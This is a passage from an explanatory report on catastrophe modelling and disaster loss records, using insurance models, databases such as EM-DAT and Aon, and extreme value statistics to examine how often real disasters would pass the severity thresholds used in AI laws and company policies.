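An occurrence exceedance curve gives the probability that the largest single event in a year reaches a given loss. The table's probabilities are of this kind. An aggregate exceedance curve gives the probability that all the year's losses together reach it. For example, only the three largest events each cause a loss of at least $6 billion, and the probability that at least one of them occurs in a year is 1.24%. But a $5 billion event and a $1 billion event in the same year would also reach $6 billion together, as would two $5 billion events. Including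 such combinations raises the probability to 1.68%.

The gap between the occurrence and aggregate curves narrows for the largest losses. The chance that one event costs at least $250 billion is 0.050%, and the chance that the year's total reaches that amount is 0.052%. These are close because a year that bad almost always has one enormous event. California and New York count harm from a single incident, so the occurrence curve is the right one for their thresholds. An AI system that caused many medium-sized losses would look much less dangerous on that curve than on the aggregate curve.

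Tail value at risk is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 0.5%. It measures how large losses get beyond a given point on the curve, which neither that point nor the average annual loss shows. In the invented table, the loss with a return period of 200 years is $50 billion. An insurer facing all these losses could hold $50 billion and meet the European standard of surviving a loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded. But half of the worst 0.5% of years have a loss of $50 billion, and the other half have an average loss of $360 billion. The tail value at risk is therefore about $205 billion, about four times what the insurer holds.

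A severity threshold also doesn't show how far losses exceed it. If the $1,000 billion event cost $10,000 billion instead, the yearly chance of passing a $200 billion threshold would still be 0.25%, but the average loss above the threshold would rise from $360 billion to more than $2,000 billion.

### Why rival models disagree

The invented table gives each event a fixed cost, but nobody knows exactly what a given hurricane will cost. Modellers separate primary uncertainty, about which events will happen, from secondary uncertainty, about how much an event will cost if it happens.

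Secondary uncertainty can change the chance of reaching a loss threshold without changing the average loss. Suppose the $200 billion event is instead equally likely to cost $100 billion or $300 billion. The average annual loss is still $1.7 billion, but the yearly chance of losing at least $200 billion falls from 0.25% to 0.15%, and the chance of losing at least $300 billion rises from 0.05% to 0.15%.

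A model can represent both kinds of uncertainty and still have the wrong rates or damage ratios. Comparing rival models gives some idea of how large these errors might be. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) reports results from four commercial models that the association ran on the same policies, which covered about 293,000 structures on the Texas coast in November 2025. The table gives each model's estimates of total yearly losses from hurricanes and severe thunderstorms, using its near-term storm rates and excluding storm surge, which the association does not cover.

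| | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $413 million | $491 million | $345 million | $325 million |
| 50-year loss | $4.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 100-year loss | $6.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $5.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 1,000-year loss | $21.0 billion | $22.4 billion | $15.9 billion | $14.6 billion |

The highest estimate is 39% above the lowest for the 50-year loss and 53% above it for the 1,000-year loss. This spread matters because Texas law requires the association to have enough funding for a 1-in-50 year, and the models' estimates of that amount range from $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion.

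The disagreement is larger for someone setting a severity threshold, who fixes a loss and wants to know its probability. A year that costs $8.5 billion has a return period of 100 years in Verisk's model and roughly 200 years in Cotality's. A gap of less than 50% in dollars therefore corresponds to roughly a factor of two in probability.

Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how often hurricanes happen. Modellers can use the long-term average or adjust it for recent conditions in the Atlantic, and that choice changes the RMS estimate of average annual loss by about 10%. But estimates also differ for a single given storm. Insurance Journal compares estimates of what Andrew would cost insurers if it followed the same track today. RMS and Verisk say about $100 billion, and Clark's current firm, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), says $70 billion. Storm frequency cannot explain that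 gap, so it must come from the wind field, the property data or the damage functions. If the storm hit Miami directly, the insured loss would exceed $200 billion, which would pass OpenAI's higher threshold if "hundreds of billions" starts there.

A new version of a model can also change its estimates. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the value of the property the Texas association insured rose by 12%. Impact Forecasting's model did not change, so the 9% rise in its average annual loss is a rough estimate of the effect of the new property alone. Verisk's estimate rose by 19% with a new version of its model, while Cotality's fell by 1%. The Texas climate is unlikely to have changed enough in a year to justify either movement.

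The rival models all rely on much the same short record, so the true loss may lie outside the range of their estimates. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society give the example of estimating a 100-year hurricane loss from only 100 years of detailed data. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2011) cites its own 1999 estimate that, for an insurer operating across the United States, the true 100-year loss had about a 68% chance of lying between 50% and 230% of the modelled figure. For a modelled loss of $6 billion, that range would run from $3 billion to $13.8 billion, much wider than the spread of the four Texas estimates. Guy Carpenter says that better models have since narrowed the range, but the Texas spread probably still understates how wrong all four estimates could be.

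More computing power removes only the error that comes from simulating too few years. Clark's program simulated 2,000 years, so a 1-in-1,000-year storm would appear about twice, and chance alone could make it appear four times or not at all. Simulating 200,000 years would solve that problem, but Clark would still have to estimate the storm rates from the same record of real hurricanes.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state's reinsurance fund, deals with the disagreement by blending models. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) ranks six models by the yearly losses they predict for the fund. It gives the middle two a weight of 30% each, the second-highest and second-lowest 15% each, and the highest and lowest 5% each. This is a sensible way to set a price that has to be defensible every year, because it stops any one firm's update from moving prices very far, but it doesn't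 correct an error that all six models share.

### Modelled and actual losses

A single disaster can show that a model's damage functions are wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's probabilities are right. Suppose one model gives a certain loss a 1% chance each year and another gives it a 2% chance. The chance of 50 years without such a loss is 61% under the first model and 36% under the second, so a record like that would favour the first model slightly, but not enough to choose between them.

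Clark recognised this in 1986, writing that there were no actual data to compare with the model's output, the distribution of losses. Modellers could check whether the simulated storms resembled real ones and, when they had claims from a suitable storm, could also check the damage functions. She also doubted that anyone should adjust a model to fit a handful of events, since its purpose was to estimate long-run costs rather than predict individual losses. Verisk says it checks every component against historical events and has outside scientists review the models. These checks are worthwhile, but they mostly test the parts for which data exist.

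Andrew was a good result for AIR, whose early estimate of $13 billion was 16% below the final cost. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, went less well. Kneuer collected the modelling firms' estimates five days after the storm and compared what they left out. The estimates of insured loss changed considerably over the following weeks:

| Source | Date | Insured loss | What it covered |
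|---|---|---|---|
| EQECAT | September 2, 2005 | $9–17 billion | Mainly wind |
| AIR | September 2, 2005 | $12–26 billion | Mainly wind |
| RMS | September 2, 2005 | $20–35 billion | Mainly wind, plus offshore rigs |
| RMS, revised | September 9, 2005 | $40–60 billion | Included $15–25 billion for the New Orleans flood |
| Property Claim Services | October 4, 2005 | $34.4 billion | Preliminary estimate of insured property losses |

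The revised RMS figures come from Claims Journal's *RMS* (2005). The last row comes from *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005) by ISO, whose Property Claim Services unit compiles loss figures for the industry. EQECAT's highest estimate was only half of ISO's October figure, and the revised RMS range was above it. AIR Worldwide later settled on $26.1 billion for wind, surge and flood together, 24% below ISO's figure. These comparisons are imperfect because the firms did not all count the same losses and ISO's figure was provisional.

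Kneuer had predicted that the first estimates would prove low. The models measured flooding only at the coastline, so they missed most of the water in New Orleans. They also left out most damage to boats and docks, as well as mould, looting and the cost of handling claims. Long evacuations kept businesses closed and raised claims for lost income. Andrew Castaldi of the reinsurer Swiss Re said in Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) that most models focused on wind, which did not seem to be the main problem in this storm.

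Even a perfect simulation of the flood would not have determined the insured loss. AIR Worldwide estimated that the flood in New Orleans did $22.6 billion of damage and that storm surge did another $16.2 billion elsewhere in Louisiana. Standard home insurance excluded flooding, so the insurers' share depended on the wording of policies and on whether courts decided that wind or water had ruined a particular house.

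Modelling errors can be larger for individual insurers than for the industry as a whole. Castaldi said that local insurers' modelled losses in the 2004 hurricane season were often wrong by a factor of two or three, typically because the property data were poor or the models left out some kinds of damage.

The 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan revealed a different weakness. Its magnitude of 9 was greater than official hazard maps had allowed for on that stretch of coast, so a model built on those maps would have had no such earthquake in its event set, and good damage functions could not have made up for the omission. Verisk notes that natural disasters in 2011, including this one, cost insurers $110 billion without bankrupting any of them, and it gives catastrophe modelling much of the credit. Insurers had become better prepared since Andrew, and Churney and Ma report that no insurer's failure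 was attributed to Katrina. But survival is weak evidence that the modelled probabilities were right, because an insurer can survive because it holds plenty of capital or because a government shares the loss, as Japan's does for household earthquake insurance.

Kneuer thought the models handled losses with return periods of about 25 to 75 years very well. He said modellers had to extrapolate from smaller events to estimate losses rarer than one in 250 years. Any such extrapolation requires an assumption about how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger, for instance that they follow a power law.

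### Criticism of hand-built event sets

Modellers still build most event sets with the same general method they used in the 1990s, and some critics think AI can now replace it. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) describes the usual approach as copying and varying a few hundred historical events to produce tens of thousands. A major model can take more than two years and cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, so many poorer regions have none.

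Gao also objects to firms dividing the world into separate models, such as one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for European winter storms. Weather patterns such as El Niño affect several regions at once, but modellers have to estimate these connections separately and enter them by hand. A reinsurer that covers both Florida and China could therefore misjudge the chance of two bad losses in the same year. Most event sets also record only a storm's peak, not its day-by-day development. This matters for crops, because a flood that would destroy them in June might do little damage after the harvest.

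Gao instead proposes using an AI weather forecasting model to generate imaginary weather. The model starts from the real weather on some date and forecasts several days ahead. Gao then feeds the last day of the forecast back in as a new starting point and repeats the process. The result may be a realistic sequence of global weather in which storms form on their own, even though it is useless as a forecast after a couple of weeks. Since the weather is global and continuous, storms in different regions should be related to each other in roughly the way real ones are.

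So far Gao has tested only the first stage, with 50 years of simulated weather and a search for cyclones around North America. The test showed that the method could run with about a tenth of the usual computation or less. Gao did not compare the storms with insured losses or with a commercial model, and 50 years is far too short to estimate a 1-in-200-year loss. Gao acknowledges that AI weather models tend to smooth out extremes, which are the events insurers care about, and proposes adjusting the simulated storms until their strength and frequency match the historical record. That seems reasonable, but the estimated rates of the worst storms would again depend on about a century of data.

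KCC took a more conservative position in a white paper published in August 2026. *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the company thinks AI can improve the components of a catastrophe model but should not replace the overall framework. KCC expects AI to cut update times from months to days. It sells catastrophe models, so it has an interest in keeping the framework. KCC's and Gao's positions overlap, however, because Gao would still pass the simulated storms through conventional vulnerability and financial modules.

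KCC expects the largest gains for frequent hazards such as thunderstorms, winter storms and wildfires. It already processes more than 30 gigabytes of weather data a day for its thunderstorm model and compares the results with actual claims. Modellers can learn quickly from these hazards because many events occur each year. Faster updates would help much less with the largest hurricanes, because decades might pass before the next useful observation.

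## How often have disasters passed the AI thresholds?

Loss records give a first check on an AI severity threshold because they show how often real disasters have been that large. Two thresholds cover most of the range in AI laws and policies. The lower is 50 deaths or $1 billion, as in the Californian and New York laws, although those also count serious injuries. The upper is 1,000 deaths or $100 billion, a little below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Worldwide, natural disasters pass the lower threshold about once a week. They probably pass the upper threshold several times a year on deaths, but only about once every three years on dollar losses.

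### The main loss records

Researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run the Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, since 1988. It lists more than 27,000 natural disasters and accidents since 1900, according to EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026). Two reinsurers keep their own records. Swiss Re's sigma database includes man-made disasters, while Munich Re's NatCatSERVICE covers only natural ones. Property Claim Services (PCS), now part of Verisk, has estimated insured losses from American catastrophes since 1949.

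The fifth record is a list of American weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept it until May 2025, when the Trump administration formally stopped the updates (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit Climate Central then hired Adam Smith, who had led the work at NOAA, and relaunched the list that October with the same methods. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* had 453 entries by September 2026.

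| Record | What it covers | Smallest event it admits |
|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT | Natural disasters and accidents | 10 people dead or missing, 100 people affected, an emergency declaration, or a call for international help |
| sigma | Natural and man-made disasters, including terrorism but not war | 20 dead or missing, 50 injured, 2,000 homeless, $136.3 million in economic loss, or (for most events) $68.1 million in insured loss |
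| NatCatSERVICE | Natural disasters | Any harm to people or damage to property |
| PCS | Insured catastrophes, mainly American | More than $25 million in insured loss in the United States, with many policyholders and insurers affected |
| US billion-dollar list | American weather disasters since 1980 | $1 billion in total cost, adjusted for inflation |

These entry rules determine which events are recorded, not how much harm society finds intolerable. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* gives "management and operational purposes" as the reason for its rule. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls the figures of 10 and 100 arbitrary. In its example, a village of 90 people loses nine of them to a lightning strike and copes with help from nearby, and EM-DAT would leave the event out. The PCS rules are an even clearer case. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* sets the threshold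 at $25 million in the United States and $2 billion in Japan. This difference reflects how PCS collects data rather than how much damage each country tolerates, since PCS surveys American insurers in detail and uses a cheaper method in Japan.

The rules also differ widely in how much economic loss they treat as equivalent to one death. Dividing sigma's economic threshold by its death threshold gives $6.8 million per death. *How to deal properly with a natural catastrophe database* (Kron, Steuer and colleagues, 2012) describes a Munich Re category called "devastating catastrophe", which in 2010 required more than 500 deaths or $650 million in losses. That is $1.3 million per death. The ratio in California's law is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Swiss Re and Munich Re weren't trying to put a price on a life, and California's legislators probably weren't either.

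### Counting disasters above the lower bar

The most useful counts by cost come from the broker Aon, whose *2026 Climate and Catastrophe Insight* (2026) reports an average of 46 natural disasters a year above $1 billion between 2000 and 2024, at 2025 prices. There were a record 71 in 2023 and 49 in 2025, more than half of the latter in the United States. But a rival broker, Gallagher Re, counted at least 58 for 2025, according to *2025 Natural Catastrophe Insured Losses Estimated at $129 Billion* (2026).

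Counting disasters by cost misses those that killed many people but caused little financial damage. Aon lists at least three of these for 2025: Typhoon Kalmaegi (288 deaths and $600 million), October floods in Nepal and India (84 deaths and $20 million), and floods in eastern Mexico (76 deaths and $750 million). Adding them brings the number of natural disasters that passed the lower threshold for either deaths or cost to at least 52. The true number is probably closer to 60, because an earthquake in Afghanistan, a flash flood in Nigeria and a landslide in Sudan each killed hundreds or thousands of people in places with little expensive property.

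Including accidents would raise the figure further, because Aon leaves out events such as the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) counts 90 man-made disasters that year, with 2,504 people dead or missing.

Far fewer disasters pass both halves. At least six did in 2025: the Myanmar earthquake, Hurricane Melissa, Cyclones Senyar and Ditwah, and floods in Texas and northern China. Billion-dollar disasters in rich countries often kill few people. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) lists 12 in the United States in the first half of 2026, which killed 183 people. One winter storm killed 171 of them, and the other 11 disasters killed 12 in total.

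Because these counts use total economic loss, somewhat fewer disasters would pass the property-damage test in the two state laws.

### Counting disasters above the upper bar

Nine natural disasters since 1900 have cost more than $100 billion at 2025 prices. All nine happened in 1995 or later, a rate of one every three or four years since then, although Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria all struck within about a month in 2017. Since 2000, nearly 1,200 natural disasters have cost more than $1 billion, eight have cost more than $100 billion, and two (Hurricane Katrina and the Tohoku earthquake) have cost more than $200 billion. Natural disasters above California's $1 billion threshold are therefore about 600 times as common as those above OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions", if that starts at $200 billion. Because only two disasters cost more than $200 billion, the real ratio could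 easily be half or twice that.

Whether a disaster passes a death threshold depends heavily on the source. Aon lists four disasters with more than 1,000 deaths in 2025 and EM-DAT lists five, but only three appear on both lists: the earthquakes in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and Cyclone Senyar. Aon's fourth is a summer of European heatwaves that killed an estimated 24,400 people, most of whose deaths EM-DAT had not yet recorded. EM-DAT's other two are the Nigerian flood and the Pakistani monsoon. For the flood, EM-DAT counts 500 confirmed deaths and 600 missing people, while Aon counts only the confirmed deaths. EM-DAT treats the monsoon from June to September as one disaster with 1,037 deaths, whereas Aon has a separate entry for three days in August with 450 deaths.

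Under the single-incident rule in the state laws, three months of heat or four months of rain might count as one incident or as dozens.

| Test | Number of natural disasters | Record and period | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (money only) | 46 a year | Aon, 2000–2024 | 2025 |
| $1 billion, US weather (money only) | 20 a year | Climate Central, 2016–2025 | 2026 |
| 50 deaths or $1 billion (either) | At least 52 | Aon, 2025 | 2025 |
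| 50 deaths and $1 billion (both) | At least 6 | Aon and EM-DAT, 2025 | 2025 |
| $100 billion (money only) | 9 in 31 years | Aon, 1995–2025 | 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths or $100 billion (either) | 4 or 5, all on deaths | Aon or EM-DAT, 2025 | 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths and $100 billion (both) | 5 in 31 years | Aon's losses with official death tolls, 1995–2025 | 2025 |

The upper bar's two thresholds, 1,000 deaths and $100 billion, are badly matched. In 2025, six natural disasters cost more than $10 billion, so a disaster with 1,000 deaths was about as common as one costing $10 billion and far more common than one costing $100 billion. One year is limited evidence, but 2025 wasn't unusually deadly. EM-DAT recorded 16,607 deaths and no mega-disaster that year, compared with an average of 57,429 deaths a year over the previous two decades.

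### Eleven reference events

Aon's lists leave out most of the disasters that resemble the harms AI developers worry about, such as attacks, industrial accidents, malware and epidemics. The table below includes some of each. Losses for natural disasters are Aon's, at 2025 prices. The figures for the September 11 attacks and NotPetya are older estimates adjusted for US inflation.

| Event | Deaths | Economic loss | Lower bar (50 deaths or $1 billion) | Upper bar (1,000 deaths or $100 billion) |
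|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola cyclone, 1970 | 300,000 | $0.7 billion | Deaths | Deaths |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 3,800 to more than 20,000 | No agreed figure | Deaths | Deaths |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 at first; 4,000 to 16,000 with later cancers | Hundreds of billions | Money; deaths disputed | Money; deaths disputed |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 | $60–170 billion | Both | Deaths; money disputed |
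| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | 226,000 | $32 billion | Both | Deaths |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 1,392 to 1,833 | $207 billion | Both | Both |
| Tohoku earthquake, 2011 | 18,000 to 22,000 | $342 billion | Both | Both |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | $13 billion | Money | Neither |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | About 100 | $165 billion | Both | Money |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 64 to about 3,000 | $118 billion | Both | Money; deaths disputed |
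| COVID-19, from 2020 | 7 million reported; 15 million excess in 2020–2021 | More than $10 trillion | Both | Both |

NotPetya was malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion at the time. Much of that was lost business, which might not count as property damage under the state laws. COVID-19 damaged almost no property but would pass the laws' threshold on deaths alone.

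Estimates of the loss from the September 11 attacks depend on what they include. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated $33–36 billion in property damage, clean-up and lost earnings in the city through June 2002. The city's comptroller included wider and longer-lasting effects and estimated as much as $95 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the economists' estimate is still well below $100 billion, while the comptroller's upper figure is well above it.

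Union Carbide paid a $470 million settlement after its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city at night. That is about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices, but it is only what the company agreed to pay, and the real loss may be far higher.

### Deaths in poor countries, dollars in rich ones

The Bhola cyclone killed about 3,000 times as many people as Hurricane Harvey but caused less than a two-hundredth of the damage in dollars. In what is now Bangladesh, the cyclone drowned people who owned very little, while Harvey flooded Houston. The same pattern appears between continents in EM-DAT's figures for 2025, where Asia had 73% of the deaths and 32% of the economic losses, and the Americas had 8% of the deaths and 65% of the losses.

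In 2025, 31 disasters in Africa killed 1,481 people. Swiss Re Institute estimates their total losses at about $2 billion, so at most two of them could have reached $1 billion.

A threshold based on money alone would therefore exclude most of the world's deadliest disasters, and one based on deaths alone would exclude destruction on the scale of Hurricane Harvey. Joining the two figures with "or" includes both kinds, which suits AI because a cyberattack on a rich country might resemble NotPetya, while a pathogen released in a poor one might be more like Bhola. But the yearly count then depends mostly on whichever figure is easier to reach. At the upper threshold that is the death figure, so raising the money figure from $100 billion to $500 billion would hardly change the total.

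"And" would make the threshold much stricter. It would exclude the Indian Ocean tsunami from the upper bar, despite 226,000 deaths.

### Adjusting for inflation, population and wealth

The absence of any $100 billion disaster before 1995 doesn't mean that earlier storms and earthquakes were weaker. There was less property for them to destroy, and adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for that, as Clark's example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake showed. Insurers use a fuller correction, called normalisation:

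normalised loss = original loss × inflation × population growth × growth in real wealth per person.

Hurricane Andrew caused $27 billion of economic loss in 1992, which Aon converts to $63 billion at 2025 prices, well short of the upper bar. But Miami-Dade County, where the storm did its worst damage, now has about 40% more people. If each resident also owns 60% more property after inflation, the normalised loss is $63 billion × 1.4 × 1.6, or about $141 billion, which passes the bar.

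The 60% is an assumption, but a rough check suggests it is reasonable. Applying the same two factors to Andrew's insured loss, $37 billion at 2025 prices, gives $83 billion, and modelling firms estimate that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers $70–100 billion. Normalisation can still overstate a loss, because it ignores improvements such as Florida's stricter building code.

Specialists disagree about whether to use inflation-adjusted or normalised losses. Aon adjusts its rankings only for inflation, because the results reflect costs people actually bore, and calls normalised losses hypothetical. Kron and colleagues, who worked at Munich Re, argue that only normalised data allow comparisons across times and places. The choice should depend on the question. Inflation-adjusted losses show whether a disaster has ever cost $100 billion, but someone setting a threshold usually needs to know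 how often the hazards of the past century would cost that much now, which normalised losses show.

Death tolls need a different correction. Bangladesh has more than twice as many people as in 1970, but it now has cyclone warnings and shelters, so multiplying the Bhola cyclone's death toll by population growth would greatly overstate how many people a similar cyclone would kill today.

A fixed money threshold also becomes easier to pass each year as the amount of property grows. Even after adjusting for inflation, the number of American billion-dollar disasters rose from about three a year in the 1980s to 20 a year in 2016–2025. Climate Central attributes the rise to more extreme weather and to more people and property at risk. Swiss Re Institute estimates that growth in insured property and other exposure accounts for more than 80% of the long-term increase in insured weather losses worldwide.

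Record keepers, unlike California and New York, adjust their monetary thresholds to allow for some of this. Swiss Re raised sigma's threshold for economic loss from $86.6 million in 2010 to $136.3 million in 2025. Munich Re raised its threshold for a devastating catastrophe from $275 million in the 1980s to $650 million in 2010, but kept its threshold of 500 deaths.

### What the records miss

Older records are more likely to miss small disasters. *Making historic loss data comparable over time and place* (Eichner, Steuer and Löw, 2017) describes this as a bias that changes over time, which can make small disasters seem to have become more frequent when only the reporting has improved. The effect on the upper bar should be smaller, since a disaster that kills thousands of people is hard to overlook. But early figures for large disasters are still rough. The toll of 300,000 for Bhola is an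 estimate, and other estimates run as high as 500,000.

Slow deaths, such as those from heat and drought, are a bigger problem, even in recent data. Munich Re's *Natural disasters in 2024* (2025) gave a first estimate of about 11,000 deaths for the year, but Aon's figure is now 70,550. Much of the gap probably comes from heatwaves, because researchers have to estimate heat deaths afterwards by comparing total deaths with the number expected. Drought is worse still because, according to EM-DAT, its sources don't usually report drought deaths at all. Yet one estimate for Somalia is 71,100 excess deaths during 30 months of drought and famine.

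Puerto Rico's government first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria, which is below the upper threshold. A year later it passed that threshold by adopting an estimate of 2,975 from researchers at George Washington University, who included people who died because the power, roads and hospitals failed. At Chernobyl, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, too few to reach even the lower threshold. United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people with the highest exposure, and estimates that cover the rest of Europe are much higher. AI severity thresholds set no time limit for counting deaths, so a developer could defend using either the early count or the later estimate.

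Measuring the financial losses from COVID-19 raises the same difficulty. The International Monetary Fund projected that world output from 2020 to 2024 would be $13.8 trillion lower than forecast before the pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated a loss of $16 trillion for the United States alone, but about half of that was the value they placed on deaths and ill health. Using their figure in a threshold that counts deaths separately would count those deaths twice. Economists also disagree about how much of the lost output was due to the virus and how much to lockdowns, since people would have restricted some of their own activity anyway.

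The databases are weakest for the kinds of disaster that AI might cause. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits man-made disasters to unintentional accidents, which rules out terrorism. EM-DAT also covers epidemics inconsistently because it has no standard rule for which outbreaks to include, as *What makes an epidemic a disaster* points out. PCS tracks cyber catastrophes only if they cause at least $250 million in insured losses, according to Verisk.

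### What the counts mean for a threshold

Governments, insurers and aid agencies deal with about 50 disasters a year that meet the lower threshold, or roughly one a week worldwide, so a single one is unlikely to threaten a large country's stability. OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably cite this as a reason to reserve their strictest measures for larger disasters.

A threshold of 50 deaths isn't necessarily too low just because natural disasters often pass it. Airlines and regulators treat every crash on the scale of the Air India one as a failure that must be investigated and kept from happening again, even though natural disasters of that size are common. People may also be less willing to accept deaths that a company could have prevented than deaths from an earthquake. The records can't be used to decide how much that difference should count. But a single AI-related disaster at the lower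 threshold would add only about 2% to the yearly number of natural ones, so the case for treating it differently must depend on something other than its size.

The counts can also help a company match the death and dollar figures in a threshold. If it wanted both to mark equally rare disasters, it would pair 1,000 deaths with something nearer $10 billion than $100 billion. It might have good reasons to choose a different pairing, for instance if it cared more about lives than property, but it could then do so knowing that the two figures differ in rarity.

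The disaster lists are almost no help with Anthropic's comparison to COVID-19. Aon's ranking excludes droughts and heatwaves, and its deadliest event since 1950 is the Bhola cyclone. The reported death toll of COVID-19 is more than 20 times as high. Estimating the yearly probability of a disaster that kills millions requires using the history of epidemics or extrapolating from much smaller disasters.

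## How far can a short loss record be extrapolated?

A statistician with a record of only 20 disasters can typically estimate the frequency of disasters ten times as large to within a factor of about three. For disasters a hundred times as large, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nearly eight in either direction, even if the method is sound and the underlying risk never changes. Estimating the yearly chance of another COVID-19 may require extrapolating that far, because few epidemics have killed millions of people. The methods for such extrapolation come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events near or beyond the largest on record.

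### Heights and disasters

Human height is easy to extrapolate. The average American is about 1.7 metres tall and the tallest man on record was 2.72 metres, so nobody comes close to twice the average. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagined a country where heights had the same average but varied as much as the sizes of wars do. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the record-holder, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Another 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring these people in random order would measure many tiny people before reaching a giant who changed the average completely.

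Clauset's imaginary heights follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by the same factor, set by the tail index. With an index of 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, and with an index of 0.7 they are a fifth as common. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very large values remain fairly likely.

### Where the tail begins

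Small losses often follow a different pattern from large ones, so statisticians usually fit a curve to the large ones alone. In the peaks-over-threshold method, they choose a cut-off, ignore every loss below it, and look at how far the remaining losses exceed it. Theorists showed in the 1970s that, under mild conditions, these excesses come close to a single family of curves as the cut-off rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

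chance that a loss above the cut-off exceeds it by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the probability of a loss falls much faster as its size increases. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

The cut-off is hard to choose because a high one leaves too few losses to fit, while a low one lets ordinary losses distort the curve. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose it and finds that none works best in every case. The paper suggests keeping at least 20 losses above the cut-off.

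To choose a cut-off, statisticians often start with plots. A mean-excess plot shows the average amount by which losses exceed each possible cut-off. For a power law with an index of 1.5, losses above $1 billion exceed it by $2 billion on average, and losses above $10 billion exceed it by $20 billion. The plot of a power law is therefore a rising straight line, so the statistician looks for the point where the plot becomes straight. For a parameter-stability plot, they refit the curve at each cut-off and look for the point where ξ stops changing. A Hill plot is used in much the same way, but with a simpler estimate of the tail index based on the logarithms of the largest losses. Belzile and Davison warn that Hill plots are notoriously hard to read because the line can be very jagged.

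The choice of cut-off matters less when the record is long and the tail is fairly light. Belzile and Davison tried 14 methods on summer rainfall in Padua between 1878 and 2016. The methods that picked a single cut-off kept from 34 to 663 rainy days, but all 14 estimates of the heaviest daily rainfall in 100 years lay between 108 and 125 millimetres. Disaster losses are harder to extrapolate because their tails are much heavier and the records contain fewer large events.

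Statisticians call this cut-off a threshold, but it marks where a formula starts to fit, not where harm becomes severe. Researchers have used cut-offs of 10 deaths for terrorist attacks and 200,000 for epidemics. An epidemic with 150,000 deaths therefore falls below its cut-off while an attack with 11 deaths falls above its own, even though the epidemic is clearly more serious. A pure power law also has no natural dividing line above the cut-off, because events ten times larger are rarer by the same factor wherever one starts. The shape of the curve therefore can't be used to find the point where severe harm begins.

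### From $1 billion to $100 billion

If losses above some amount u follow a pure power law, the share of them that exceed a larger amount x is

share = (u/x)^tail index.

The table applies this to losses above $1 billion. The last column uses Aon's average of 46 natural disasters a year above that amount.

| Tail index | Share above $100 billion | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% | Nearly two a year |
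| 1.0 | 1% | One every two years |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | One every 22 years |

The eight natural disasters above $100 billion since 2000 are about 0.67% of those above $1 billion, which corresponds to a Pareto tail index of about 1.1.

Most kinds of disaster have a much shorter record. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. This follows from a result Belzile and Davison give for the Hill estimator. With 20 losses and an estimated index of 1.0, the standard error is about 0.22 and the approximate 95% range is 0.56 to 1.44. The share of disasters with losses above $100 billion could therefore be from 0.13% to 7.6%. At 46 events a year, that means anywhere from one such disaster every 16 years to more than three a year.

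With 80 losses, the range narrows to between 0.36% and 2.8%, but collecting that many might take four times as long. Extrapolating further widens the range again. With 20 losses, the share above $1 trillion could be anywhere from 0.005% to 2.1%, which is more than a 400-fold difference. These ranges also assume that the power law is exactly right, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Averages that never settle

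The tail index determines whether losses have a finite average. With an index of 1, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as common as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, but ten times as large. The two ranges therefore add the same amount to the average, and so does every tenfold range after them. The formula sets no upper limit on losses, so the sum never stops growing and the average is infinite. With an index of 0.7, each range adds twice as much as the last. With an index of 1.5, each adds about a third as much, and losses above $1 billion average $3 billion.

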